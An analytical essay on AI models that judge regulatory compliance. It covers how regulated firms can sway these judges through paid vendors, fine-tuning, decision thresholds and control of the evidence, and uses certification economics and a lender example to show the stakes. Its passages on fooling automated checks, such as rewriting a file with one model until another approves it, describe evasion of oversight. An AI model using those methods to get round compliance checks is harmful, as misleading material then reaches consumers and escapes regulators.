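# When regulated firms pay for, train or tune the models that judge their compliance

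## Models that judge compliance, and who controls them

A judge model is an AI model that assesses whether a case, such as an advert, a product's technical file or a log of a system's actions, complies with a rule. The rule may come from a statute, a regulator's code or a firm's own policy. Many judge models are large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and respond to written instructions. Regulators use judge models to look for violations among the firms they supervise. Those firms also use them to check their own conduct before a regulator does, and either run the model themselves or pay someone else to run it.

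Companies have long paid the auditors who examine their accounts, and the seller of a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. A certifier is any party that assesses a firm or product and reports the result to others. A long-standing worry is that certifiers who depend on the firms they assess will judge them more favourably than the facts warrant. Judge models bring back this dependence, and outsiders may find it harder to see because a firm can change the standard itself by adjusting software.

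### Judge models at work

Banks and insurers use judge models to screen their marketing. One product, Saifr's *Marketing compliance review for banking*, checks adverts against US rules on lending, savings accounts and unfair or deceptive practices. It processes each document as a whole, since an advert can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is true. The US insurer Prudential Financial uses a similar service from Norm Ai. In an account the vendor published (Norm Ai, 2026), Prudential's managers say that generative AI had multiplied their marketing output five- to tenfold and that the compliance team was at capacity. The software now goes through each text line by line, flags passages that may break a rule, cites the rule and proposes other wording. Marketers run a draft through it before sending it to compliance staff, who make the final check.

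The EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that scores credit applicants, to assess the systems' compliance before putting them on the market. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that this takes up to two and a half days' work and €7,500 per system, and tests whether language models can assess compliance from a system's documentation. The researchers had a model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems. Three legal experts scored each excerpt from 1 (compliance very improbable) to 5 (very probable), and ten models then scored the same excerpts. The best model came within a point of the experts' median on all but seven excerpts.

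Before a model returns a verdict of "complies" or "violates", it usually produces something like an estimated probability that the case breaks the rule. Whoever sets up the system picks a decision threshold, the estimated probability above which the model reports a violation. If the model rates a message at 45%, the system blocks it when the threshold is 30% but sends it when the threshold is 60%. A language model that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but the wording of its instructions can have a similar effect. When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o for "harsh" and "critical" answers, its tendency to score more generously than the experts shrank, but its agreement with them got worse on every other measure.

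Errors come in two kinds. A false pass is a violation that the judge model clears, and a false alarm is lawful conduct that it reports as a violation. Raising the threshold trades false alarms for false passes, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a model that is better at telling lawful cases from unlawful ones can cut both. (The technical vocabulary is treacherous here. "False positive" usually means a false alarm, but Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, use it for a false pass, because for them the positive finding is compliance.)

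One way to get a better model is to fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on chosen examples. For each of many thousands of cases, the trainer supplies the desired verdict and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that verdict more probable. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with a small open model and about 496,000 examples built from Chinese financial regulations, then trained it further on questions it had generated itself. They measured the result with F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The score rose from about 17 to 90 on users' questions to a financial chatbot, and from about 23 to 85 on the chatbot's answers. Far larger general-purpose models without this training reached at most 79 on the questions and 64 on the answers.

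Gains of that size explain why firms want tuned models. But fine-tuning moves a model towards the verdicts in its training examples, right or wrong, so it matters a great deal who chose the examples.

### Four ways to influence a verdict

A firm can influence the verdict on its conduct by choosing or paying the assessor, training or tuning the assessor's model, or supplying the cases the model sees.

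A firm that can choose its assessor can try several and keep the most lenient. Software could make this easy. A bank could run last year's adverts through three products to see which one flagged the fewest.

An assessor paid by its client has a reason to keep that client happy, and vendors' advertising gives some idea of what clients want. Norm Ai's *Regulated Content Review* advertises a cut of more than 80% in the rate at which compliance staff reject material. The drafts reaching staff may be better, but a softer standard would produce the same figure. Persado (2025) sells banks a tool that scores marketing copy for legal risk and also offers "high-performing" replacements, so the same company handles both legal risk and response rates. Money can also reach vendors through investment. Bloomberg Law's *Blackstone, Vanguard Invest Funds in Compliance AI Startup* (2025) reports that funds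 tied to Citi, Vanguard, TIAA and New York Life have invested in Norm Ai. These investments give parts of the regulated industry a stake in a company whose models judge such firms, though they are not evidence that anyone influenced a verdict.

A firm can tune a model by fine-tuning it, moving the threshold, rewriting the instructions, or correcting individual verdicts and having the vendor feed the corrections back into the system. At Prudential, the vendor's "legal engineers", who turn rules into software, worked with the compliance team to encode the insurer's policies, product language and tone. Norm Ai promises clients that each review will reflect "how your organization interprets and applies regulation".

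A firm that supplies the cases can influence a judge model's verdicts even if it has no control over the model itself. Marino and Lane describe an automated "Inspector", in effect a judge model that repeatedly checks an AI system against the law. They warn that the Inspector will clear a non-compliant system if it receives the facts that reveal the violation late or not at all. Such omissions can be honest or deliberate. Marino and colleagues expect that some developers could write their technical documentation to get the verdict they want.

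### Three arrangements

The number of these routes open to a firm depends on who runs the model. The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), built its own Active Ad Monitoring system, which processed more than 60 million adverts from social media, search engines and websites in 2025. The models flag possible breaches and ASA staff decide whether to act. When the ASA used the system to check adverts against a whole section of its code, it gave the language model examples from its own past rulings, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. An advertiser has almost no influence over such a model, because it does not choose the examples and cannot withhold an advert it has already published.

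A firm may instead pay a third party to judge its material. This has a human precedent in British finance, where authorised firms approve adverts for businesses that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has not authorised. The FCA reviewed ten of these approvers. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards* (2026) reports that some had approved adverts with unsubstantiated claims and some had relied on third-party templates instead of doing their own checks. The summary gives no rates and does not link the lapses to fees, so it is evidence only that outside approvers sometimes fail.

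A firm can also run the model itself. Deutsche Bank is working with Google Cloud on a language model that will look for anomalies in orders and trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026).

| | Model run by the regulator | Third party paid by the firm | Model run by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Regulator | Firm | Firm |
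| Who pays | Regulator | Firm | Firm |
| Who tunes the model | Regulator | Third party, often to the firm's wishes | Firm, perhaps with a supplier |
| Who supplies the cases | Regulator, or the firm where the law relies on its filings | Firm | Firm |

Real cases don't always fit one column. Prudential's arrangement falls somewhere between a paid third party and a model of its own, because it pays an outside vendor but its own policies shape the logic and its own staff can override any suggestion. A firm can also still influence the result when a regulator runs the model. If a regulator used one to check technical files under the EU AI Act, it would be judging documents that the developer wrote. Marino and Lane see value in having a regulator or an arm's-length auditor operate the Inspector as an external check, but note that an outsider may lack access to parts of the system and so give a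 less detailed diagnosis.

### Why firms tune, and what tuning can hide

Firms have good reasons to tune the models that judge their compliance. A general model may have little information about a particular mortgage or annuity, or about a firm's internal policies that go beyond the law. Dou and colleagues adapted their model to ten policy documents from sources outside its original training data, then tested it on 100 questions that experts had written to break those policies. F1 rose from 68 to 94, equivalent to catching 88 violations instead of 52.

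Reducing false alarms is another legitimate reason for a firm to tune the model that judges its compliance. Each false alarm takes a reviewer's time and delays a lawful message, and a compliance team with five times its old workload cannot handle many. Reviewers who see too many may also stop reading the alerts carefully. Confidentiality is a further reason for a firm to do the training itself. Developers publish almost none of their real technical documents, so Marino and colleagues had to invent theirs. If the best training examples are inside the firm, the firm or a contractor it trusts is best placed to train on them.

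A firm could also cite any of these reasons to justify loosening the standard. All 100 questions in the adaptation test were violations, so the test could measure false passes but not false alarms. A model that had simply become more likely to flag anything would also have scored better. A firm could make the opposite error by checking its tuned model only on lawful messages that the old version had wrongly blocked. The results would seem to show only improvement, because the check could not detect new false passes.

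The benchmark that Dou and colleagues built contains a request of this kind. The user complains that the risk controls on small, frequent transactions produce too many false positives, then asks about changing how merchants are registered and about a whitelist that would make the checks less sensitive for chosen partners. The user adds, "We're not trying to bypass compliance". The experts labelled the request a failure of internal control. Three of the models tested treated it as a routine fix and rated it safe.

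A firm can lower the standard its model applies without acting in bad faith. Suppose it fine-tunes the model on its own past approvals, and its reviewers have for years been slightly lenient about what counts as a clear disclosure. The model will be lenient in the same way, and more consistently than the reviewers were. Because the training examples are confidential, a regulator who examines the finished system may be unable to tell whether fine-tuning made the model better suited to the firm or just less strict.

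### The forecast of automated compliance

How much this matters depends on how much of the work AI takes over, and some legal scholars expect it to take over most of it. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will push the cost of complying with most regulations close to zero. He argues that compliance is mostly simpler legal work, such as interpreting rules, assessing risk and writing reports. He reviews the duties in the EU AI Act and finds that AI can at least partly automate each one. His prediction covers only the cost of the paperwork and the judgment that goes into it. AI would not reduce the expense of, for example, dismantling a police force's facial recognition system to comply with a ban.

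O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) say they are on opposite sides of the dispute over how heavily to regulate AI. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, they share the forecast but expect more work to be left over. AI cannot shorten a compulsory six-month wait before release, and some safety tests require human testers. Ohm makes similar exceptions for board scrutiny and public consultation, and he does not present his essay as a complete proof. Most of his examples are also about producing documents, not judging them. But the two are hard to separate, because once a model can draft a technical file in minutes, a check that takes a person two days becomes the bottleneck, as it did at Prudential.

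Control over the judge matters more when review is automated, partly because one setting in a judge model affects every case, whereas a lenient human reviewer affects only the cases they handle. Prudential's head of generative AI counts it as a benefit that every compliance comment now rests on the same interpretation of policy, which it is if that interpretation is sound. The quality of the information firms supply also matters more. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, observe that regulated firms commonly submit inaccurate or outdated data and that many agencies lack the resources to pursue them. O'Keefe and Frazier hope AI will help, but it will not if the same firms supply the model's data and nobody checks it.

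The verdicts may also gain legal force. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that some AI laws should take effect only once an automated tool can cheaply determine which models they cover, for example with error rates of at most 1% in each direction. They also raise the idea of a safe harbour, which would protect firms from some liability if they properly use an approved compliance model. A lenient verdict could then protect a firm from liability as well as speed up a marketing campaign.

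### An example: the lender's messages

To illustrate the trade-offs, suppose a consumer lender writes 1,000 marketing messages a month, and its own judge model clears or blocks each one before it goes out. Of these, 900 are lawful and 100 are misleading. A misleading email might offer "0% interest" without saying that the rate lasts three months. Such problems are common enough in practice. In the UK, firms withdrew or amended nearly 20,000 financial promotions in 2024 after the FCA intervened, almost twice as many as the year before.

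The lender's model judges 1,000 messages a month, 100 of them misleading, so it can make at most 100 false passes and 900 false alarms. If it cleared every message, the lender could truthfully report 90% accuracy even though every misleading message reached a customer. The lender also learns of false alarms sooner, because the person who wrote a blocked message complains the same day. A misleading message that the model clears brings in borrowers, and the lender may learn of the mistake only months later, from a customer or the regulator, or never.

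## Economic models of certifiers paid by the firms they assess

A lender loses nothing from a false pass that nobody discovers, and neither would an outside certifier. Since the 1990s, economists have built mathematical models to work out when certifiers will be honest anyway. The models usually involve a seller who knows how good a product is, buyers who don't, and a certifier who can find out and is normally paid by the seller. Many of the models are about credit rating, where having the seller pay is called issuer-pays, but the logic applies to any paid assessor.

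Rating agencies defend the issuer-pays model by arguing that an agency that sold false ratings would ruin its reputation and soon have no customers. Simple algebra shows how much protection reputation gives.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a certifier earns a profit of P each year from honest work. A client offers it a one-off gain of b for a false pass, through a bribe, a higher fee or a promise of other business. With probability q, the false pass is discovered within the year and every customer leaves for good.

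Profit next year is worth less to the certifier than profit today, so it multiplies next year's profit by a discount factor d, a number below 1. It multiplies profit two years away by d², and so on. Exposure therefore costs it dP + d²P + d³P + ..., which adds up to dP/(1 − d). The certifier refuses the offer if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

b ≤ q × dP/(1 − d)

With a discount factor d of 0.9, the future business is worth nine years' profit. If the chance of exposure, q, is 0.1, the certifier turns down only offers worth up to 0.9 years' profit. If q is 0.5, the limit rises to 4.5 years' profit. Impatience matters as much as exposure. A manager who plans to leave soon might have a d of 0.5, which lowers the limit to half a year's profit when q is 0.5.

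The limit is the same if the offer recurs every year. A certifier that always accepts collects P + b a year but survives each year with probability 1 − q, so its expected income is worth (P + b)/(1 − d(1 − q)). Honest work is worth P/(1 − d), and requiring this to be at least as high gives the same inequality.

### Why honest certification has to be profitable

Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, derives a version of this condition in which q = 1, because buyers always learn a product's true quality after using it. In each period a producer brings one item to market. Its quality, meaning what buyers would pay if they knew it, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Without a certifier, buyers pay the average, 0.5, so producers of above-average items receive less than their items are worth.

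If a certifier offers honest tests at a price p, producers with quality above 2p buy one, and the rest sell their items untested for p, the average quality of untested items. An untested producer would gain 1 − p from a false top grade, so that is the largest bribe it would pay. If testing costs nothing, the certifier's most profitable price is 0.25. Half of all producers then buy a test, and the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per period. The largest bribe is 0.75, or six periods' profit, and the certifier refuses it only if d is at least 0.857.

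Strausz finds that an honest certifier may have to charge more than the price that maximises its profit. A higher price leaves a bad producer with less to gain from a false grade, and near the profit-maximising price it barely reduces the certifier's income. In the example, a price of 0.29 lowers the required d only from 0.857 to 0.854. Competition has a larger effect. If two certifiers charged the original price and each expected half of the future work, each would have half as much to lose and would need a d of 0.92. Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly, and that price competition will tend to leave only one certifier in the market.

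The model implies that the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the US law of 2002 that separated auditing from consulting after the Enron accounting scandal, could make capture of auditors more likely. The Act separated the two because consulting contracts can serve as disguised bribes. But these contracts are also future income that an auditor would lose if caught lying, so removing them also removes a reason to be honest. The model cannot show which effect is larger.

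It does explain why outside certifiers exist. A producer could try to build its own reputation for honest claims, but if ten producers take turns selling, each waits ten periods between sales and would need a d of about 0.96 to stay honest. An outside certifier serving all ten needs a d of only 0.85, because taking a bribe from one client would put its future business with all of them at risk.

### What an honest certifier keeps back

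A certifier that never lies can still be uninformative. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that commits in advance to what it will reveal about the products it tests. Over a range of settings, its most profitable choice is to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

In Strausz's example, a certifier that publishes every product's exact quality earns at most 0.125 per period. If it instead certifies everything, buyers value a certified item at the average, 0.5, and assume that a producer without a certificate is hiding the worst possible quality, 0. Every producer will therefore pay up to 0.5 for a certificate that carries no information, and the certifier earns four times as much.

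Lizzeri's result depends on special assumptions. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, point out that in his setting better information changes who gets the money but creates no value, and that the certifier must charge the same fee for every certificate. If it can charge more for a better certificate, full disclosure can be just as profitable. Information also becomes more valuable when producers can choose their quality. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, find that a certifier then raises quality, though not to the level producers would choose if buyers could see it themselves.

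Coarse verdicts are common. Harbaugh and Rasmusen note in *Coarse Grades* that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, a US product-safety tester, issue pass/fail labels and typically keep the exact results confidential. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance meets a standard, whereas the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its exact energy use. A coarse verdict isn't proof of a bad motive, because some deliberate vagueness can help a certifier stay credible, as Pollrich and Wagner (2013) show in *Opacity and Honest Certification*. If a certificate reveals nothing, for example, nobody gains by bribing for a better one.

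A buyer or regulator who sees only a judge model's verdict of "complies" does not know the decision threshold, and so cannot tell how strict the model is.

### Shopping among unbiased raters

Published ratings can be too favourable even if every rater is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that every rating agency reports its honest estimate, which contains some random error. The seller sees the ratings before choosing which to publish, and some buyers don't allow for the ones it leaves out.

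If two unbiased raters make independent errors that follow a bell curve, the higher of their two ratings is on average too high by 0.56 standard deviations, a measure of the typical size of an error. With three raters, the figure is 0.85. Because the inflation is proportional to the size of the errors, assets that are hard to assess get the most inflated ratings. Sellers also have more reason to shop for ratings when an asset is complex, because the ratings differ enough to make hiding the worst ones profitable. Ratings of a simple asset hardly differ, so the seller may as well publish them all to reassure buyers.

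Rating shopping works only if some buyers don't know how many ratings the seller commissioned, because buyers who knew would treat a missing rating as bad news. It also requires raters who make different mistakes. If the errors of two raters had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation would be 0.28 standard deviations, half as large as with independent errors. Compliance products from different vendors may run on the same underlying language model and make many of the same errors, so a firm would gain less by trying several of them than the number of brands suggests. It might gain more by trying differently tuned versions of one model, which the next section calculates.

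### Trusting buyers, booms and competition

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model sellers who can shop for ratings and agencies that can lie. Investments are equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad ones can default. An agency posts its fee, receives an imperfect signal of the investment's quality, and shows the seller a proposed rating. The seller pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Since no seller will pay to publish a bad rating, the agency earns its fee only by offering a good one.

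Some investors are sophisticated and see through this. Trusting investors take ratings at face value, perhaps because they manage other people's money and their pay hardly depends on the result. They buy two units of an investment with a good rating and one unit otherwise. The agency loses its reputation if it gives a good rating against its own signal and the investment then defaults. The agency therefore inflates ratings whenever the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from a damaged reputation.

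The agency can charge more for an inflated rating when a larger share of investors are trusting, since only they will overpay. Booms encourage inflated ratings because investors do less checking of their own and fewer bad investments fail, so fewer inflated ratings are exposed. If the agency's signals are right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, inflating a rating against a bad signal carries a 20% chance of exposure. If the default rate drops to 5%, that chance falls to 4%. Under the honesty condition with d = 0.9, the largest gain the agency would refuse then falls from 1.8 years' profit to 0.36.

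More accurate rating agencies are not necessarily more honest. Accuracy makes a lie more likely to be exposed, but it also makes lying more profitable, because trusting investors will pay more for investments with good ratings.

In the model, adding a second agency usually does harm, even though it lets investors compare two opinions. With honest agencies whose signals are 80% accurate, a bad investment has a 20% chance of a good rating from one agency and a 36% chance of a good rating from at least one of two. The seller publishes the good rating and sells to trusting investors at a high price. If both agencies inflate their ratings, the second is no use. However, two honest agencies do better than one that inflates, and competition can have this effect if few investors are trusting. A second good rating adds less than the first, so competing agencies can't charge as much for one and have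 less to gain by lying. This exception disappears in a two-period version of the model, where the reputation at stake is the next period's profit.

Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, while Strausz and Bolton and colleagues find that it can undermine honesty or help sellers shop for favorable verdicts. The results differ because the models make different assumptions. Lizzeri's certifiers cannot lie, so competition can only affect how much they reveal. When certifiers can lie, a new competitor leaves each of them with less to lose by doing so, and when sellers can choose which verdicts to publish, it gives them another to choose from. For judge models, lying and selective publication seem more realistic assumptions, at least where a client can adjust the vendor's software or drop one product for another without telling anyone.

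### Building a reputation and spending it

The honesty condition treats P, b and q as constants. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, let reputation change over time. Investors in their model don't know whether an agency is committed to honesty or behaving well for now, and each accurate rating makes them more confident that it is honest. The more they trust the agency, the more an inflated rating is worth. An opportunistic agency may therefore rate accurately for years, then start inflating its ratings. Bolton and colleagues summarise the result as a cycle in which the agency builds up its reputation "only to exploit this reputation later". The temptation to inflate is stronger if complex products make up more of the agency's business.

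A long clean record is thus weaker evidence of honesty than it seems, because an opportunistic certifier would also produce one before it began to cheat. Whether it cheats depends on how the business on offer now compares with the business it expects later. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, list several things that affect this balance: fee income, default rates, competition for analysts and expectations about the future. Near the end of a boom, fees are high and a rating agency expects leaner years, so b is large compared with the P it would be protecting.

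A certifier can benefit from looking tough. Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2013) study ratings that an agency publishes without the issuer's request. By issuing unfavourable ones, the agency shows investors that it can resist the temptation to inflate, and shows issuers what may happen if they refuse to buy a rating, so it can charge higher fees. A vendor of compliance software could similarly run its judge model on the public adverts of firms that aren't clients and publish the harsh scores, which might be correct and still help the vendor win clients.

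### When the law creates the demand

In all these models, buyers eventually ignore a certifier they know to be unreliable. The prospect of losing buyers' trust disciplines certifiers less under regulatory reliance, where the law attaches a benefit to a favourable verdict. If a bank may hold less capital against a highly rated bond, it has a reason to want the rating even if it knows the bond is risky.

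Opp, Opp and Harris (2013), in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, model an agency that can pay to gather information about each bond, and investors who are not fooled by its ratings. A rule that favours highly rated bonds increases their number. If the rule's benefit to those bonds is modest, ratings can become more or less informative. If the benefit is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and gives every bond the high rating, because clients are now buying the legal benefit.

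The honesty condition shows the effect on reputation. Suppose that an exposed certifier keeps a share k of its profit because the law still requires its label. Exposure now costs only (1 − k) of the previous amount:

b ≤ q × (1 − k) × dP/(1 − d)

If half the business would survive a scandal, the limit at d = 0.9 and q = 0.5 falls from 4.5 years' profit to 2.25. If all of it would survive, the certifier has no reputational reason to refuse anything. The legal benefit also makes a false pass more valuable to the client, which raises b.

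In *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston find that making certifiers more liable for their mistakes reduces outsiders' trust when organisations need certification more or less regardless of the price. They find that holding organisations liable for their own misstatements strongly deters them from making such statements and increases trust.

### When the firm supplies the evidence

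A certifier that isn't trying to please anyone can still give false passes if the firm controls the information the certifier receives. In *Credit Ratings* (Cohn, Rajan and Strobl, 2016), an issuer with a bad project can pay to distort the information that reaches the rating agency. The agency chooses how closely to screen, and both the issuer and investors can see its choice.

Closer screening can increase the temptation to cheat, because it makes a bad project less likely to get a high rating but also makes investors pay more for any project that does. Suppose 60% of projects are good and worth 1, the other 40% are bad and worth −1, and every owner of a bad project cheats. With no screening, every project gets a high rating and sells for the average value, 0.2. If screening catches half the bad projects, a highly rated project is worth 0.5. A cheat now has only a 50% chance of getting a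 high rating, but the expected payoff, before fees and the cost of cheating, has risen to 0.25. The payoff falls below its original level only when screening is very good. If screening catches 80% of bad projects, for example, the expected payoff is 0.15.

A mediocre check by a rating agency can invite more manipulation than no check, and the agency may hold back from improving its screening because of how issuers would react. If the agency can also inflate ratings, it screens even less, since there is no point in gathering information it will be tempted to ignore. Penalizing issuers for distorting evidence deters them and can also lead the agency to screen better.

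This model applies easily to judge models that assess documents, such as the technical files required by the EU AI Act. A firm could use one language model to rewrite a file until another approves it, so manipulation may take little effort. The economic model also assumes that outsiders know how good the screening is, which is less realistic here because few buyers could tell whether a vendor's model catches 50% of violations or 80%.

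### The case for letting the seller pay

None of this shows that buyers should pay instead. Stahl and Strausz compare the two arrangements in the same market, without modeling capture, and find that buyers are better informed when sellers pay for certification.

Suppose a good product is worth £10 to a buyer and costs £7 to make, a bad one is worth £2 and costs nothing to make, and the two are equally common. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most £6, so good products disappear from the market. If sellers can buy certification, good sellers will pay up to £3 for it and then sell at £10, while bad sellers won't buy it. Buyers can then infer that any uncertified product is bad, so they know the quality of everything on sale, including products that nobody tested.

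If buyers pay for the test, a buyer who skips it learns nothing. Because a test costs money, buyers check only some of the time, so bad sellers sometimes ask a high price in the hope that nobody checks, and some bad products sell as good ones. The certifier's incentives are also worse than when sellers pay. Buyers pay for tests when they are unsure, so the certifier maximises its profit by setting a price that keeps them as unsure as possible.

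Stahl and Strausz illustrate the argument with car parts. In about 80% of cases the supplier, rather than the carmaker, asks for the test. Faults tend to show up once the part is in use, so a testing firm that cheats is likely to be caught and held liable (a high q, in the terms used above).

They note that the result applies to voluntary certification, not to tests that a regulator requires. It also assumes that certifiers charge more than their costs, and a subsidised service for buyers can do better. Most importantly, it assumes an honest certifier. They think a switch to buyer-pays makes sense only if capture is significantly worse when sellers pay, and they doubt that capture depends simply on who pays, because a bad seller would like to bribe the certifier whoever commissioned the test. Changing the payer also doesn't stop a seller from tampering with the evidence. The German consumer-testing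 organisation Stiftung Warentest used to order test products directly from manufacturers, but it found that they were manipulating the samples and now buys its products off the shelf.

Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings*, offer an explanation of why firm-paid ratings survive. A rater observes how hard a company's insiders (founders, managers or large shareholders) are working to improve it, and how strong the business is for reasons outside their control. Investors who want to trade profitably already have a good idea of how hard the insiders will work, so they pay for a rating that concentrates on the strength of the business, which they know less about. An insider who may soon sell shares wants the rating to reflect effort as well, so that hard work raises the share price before the sale. A firm-paid rating combines both signals and so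 gives the insider a reason to work harder, whereas the rating that is most informative about the company's value produces the least effort.

The rater sells to firms when shares are hard to trade, or when insiders hold large stakes and may leave early. It sells to investors under the opposite conditions. Competition again has a drawback, because even the threat of a new entrant can lead the existing rater to distort its rating, which reduces effort. In a version of the model for credit ratings, managers work harder because the rating affects the terms on which the firm can refinance its debt. Requiring investors to pay would remove this benefit.

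A compliance score could work in the same way if customers, lenders or insurers responded to it, because a firm would have more reason to train its staff and fix its controls. But the paper covers which information a rating includes, not whether the rater skews the rating in the client's favour. It gives a reason to keep firm-paid assessment where lying is hard, but where lying is easy, firms may work on raising their scores instead of improving their compliance.

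### Paid vendors of judge models

A vendor that sells a judge model to many firms resembles the certifiers in these economic models because it has a reputation and future sales to lose. But it charges differently. In Bolton and colleagues' model, the agency earns nothing from a bad rating, whereas a software subscription usually costs the same whatever the verdicts. The vendor is tempted to be lenient when the contract is up for renewal, because an unhappy client can leave.

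The honesty condition can be adapted to this case. Let s be the client's share of the vendor's profit, and suppose the client will leave for good unless it gets one false pass. If the vendor refuses, it loses the fraction s of its future profit. If it agrees, it loses all of that profit with probability q, the chance of exposure. The vendor therefore does better to refuse if s ≤ q. With a 10% chance of exposure, it would agree for any client that brings in more than a tenth of its profit. If the client demands a new false pass every year, the risk of exposure accumulates, and with d = 0.9 the vendor would agree only for a client that brings in more than about 53%. Bolton and colleagues likewise find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings for their most important issuers. A young vendor with a handful of large banks as clients faces more of this pressure than one with thousands of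 small customers.

Strausz's argument for pooling clients depends on a certifier taking one bribe at a time while risking all its clients' business. A vendor that lowers the standard of a shared model can please all its clients at once, so the gain grows along with the amount at risk. The chance of exposure may grow too. If each false pass has an independent 1% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one of 100 is discovered is 63%. A vendor that tunes a separate version for each client can avoid this added risk by loosening one version and leaving the others strict.

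Discovering a false pass doesn't prove that the vendor was lenient on purpose. Strausz assumes that buyers can always detect a lie, and Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell a lie from an honest mistake after a default. Every judge model makes some mistakes, so a vendor can plausibly call any single false pass an accident. Software is easier to investigate than a human analyst if the vendor has kept the old version of the model and a record of its settings, because an investigator can run past cases through it again and see when the standard changed. If the vendor hasn't kept them, q may be very low. Many violations also never surface, unlike bond defaults.

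### Judge models that the firm owns

The reputation argument largely fails when a firm runs the judge model itself, because the model has no other customers whose business it could lose. Strausz includes a parameter for how much of a bribe's value is lost on its way to the certifier, for instance when it has to be disguised as an overpriced consulting contract. His extreme case, in which nothing is lost, is Sony Pictures, which was fined $325,000 in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. A firm that loosens its own judge model likewise keeps the whole gain and needs nobody else's agreement.

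The firm is restrained by the penalty for the violation and any damage to its own reputation. If S is the total cost of being caught, the condition becomes b ≤ q × S. Suppose a misleading email campaign would earn the lender £20,000 (b) and has a 5% chance of being discovered (q). The lender has a financial reason to block it only if discovery would cost at least £400,000.

A firm that faces costs on that scale has good reason to want an accurate judge, particularly if nobody outside the firm sees the verdicts. A false pass then can't deceive trusting buyers and only leaves the firm less informed about its own risks. This is the strongest reason not to assume that in-house judge models will be lenient. It is weaker if the people who tune the model would not bear the loss. A marketing department that must meet its sales target this quarter, for example, may care little about a fine in three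 years.

Legal recognition can reverse the incentive for the firm as a whole. Suppose a safe harbour cuts the cost of discovery by 80% for any message that an approved judge model has cleared. The £20,000 campaign is now worth running unless discovery would otherwise cost £2 million or more. The firm gains from the verdict even if it knows the verdict is wrong, much like banks that want a high rating on a risky bond. Unlike the banks, the firm doesn't have to find a rater willing to give the result it wants, because it controls the threshold.

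## Calculating how a firm's tuning shifts a model's verdicts

Arithmetic shows how far the lender would want to move that threshold, and how its model could drift to the same point even if nobody changed the setting. Nobody in the example intends to deceive. The lender's numbers are invented, so they show the direction of each effect and what it depends on, but not its size at any real firm.

### Moving the threshold

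Suppose a false alarm costs c_FA, a false pass costs c_FP, and the model puts the probability that a message is misleading at p. Blocking the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FA. Clearing it has an expected cost of p × c_FP. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p > c_FA/(c_FA + c_FP)

Elkan derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), and engineers still use it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), for example, applies it to security alerts and adds a rule that sends uncertain cases just below the threshold to a person.

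If a false pass does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, so the model should block many messages that are probably lawful. A false alarm delays the lender's own campaign, but most of the harm from a misleading advert falls on borrowers. If the lender bears only a tenth of that harm, a false pass harms it 0.9 times as much as a false alarm, and its own best threshold is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53.

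The effect on the lender's 1,000 monthly messages depends on how well the model separates lawful from misleading ones. Suppose it gives each message a suspicion score. Scores for the 900 lawful messages follow a bell curve, and scores for the 100 misleading ones follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. The model correctly converts each score into a probability that the message is misleading.

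| | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading messages blocked | 84 | 44 |
| False passes | 16 | 56 |
| False alarms | 143 | 14 |
| Verdicts that are correct | 84% | 93% |
| Total cost to everyone | 286 | 518 |
| Cost to the lender | 157 | 65 |

The higher threshold cuts the lender's costs by more than half but raises the total cost by about 80%. It also makes the model more accurate, because lawful messages are so common that accuracy depends more on avoiding false alarms than on catching violations. A lender that wanted the most accurate model would choose a threshold of 0.5, which Elkan notes standard learning methods use implicitly. That lender would catch 46 of the 100 misleading messages, hardly more than one that set the threshold to suit itself.

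A firm can also choose its threshold by experiment. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes a method that tries many thresholds on past cases and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The result depends on how those cases were recorded. Suppose the lender records every message that drew no complaint as lawful, and only one in ten misleading messages draws a complaint. Even a message that is certain to be misleading then has only a 10% chance of being recorded as a violation. That is no higher than the threshold of 0.10, so blocking nothing minimizes the recorded cost, even if the lender counts the full cost of every recorded violation.

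Staffing can have the same effect as cost. At a threshold of 0.10 the model flags 227 messages a month, and at 0.53 it flags 58. If the compliance team has time to review only 58, somebody will raise the threshold to 0.53.

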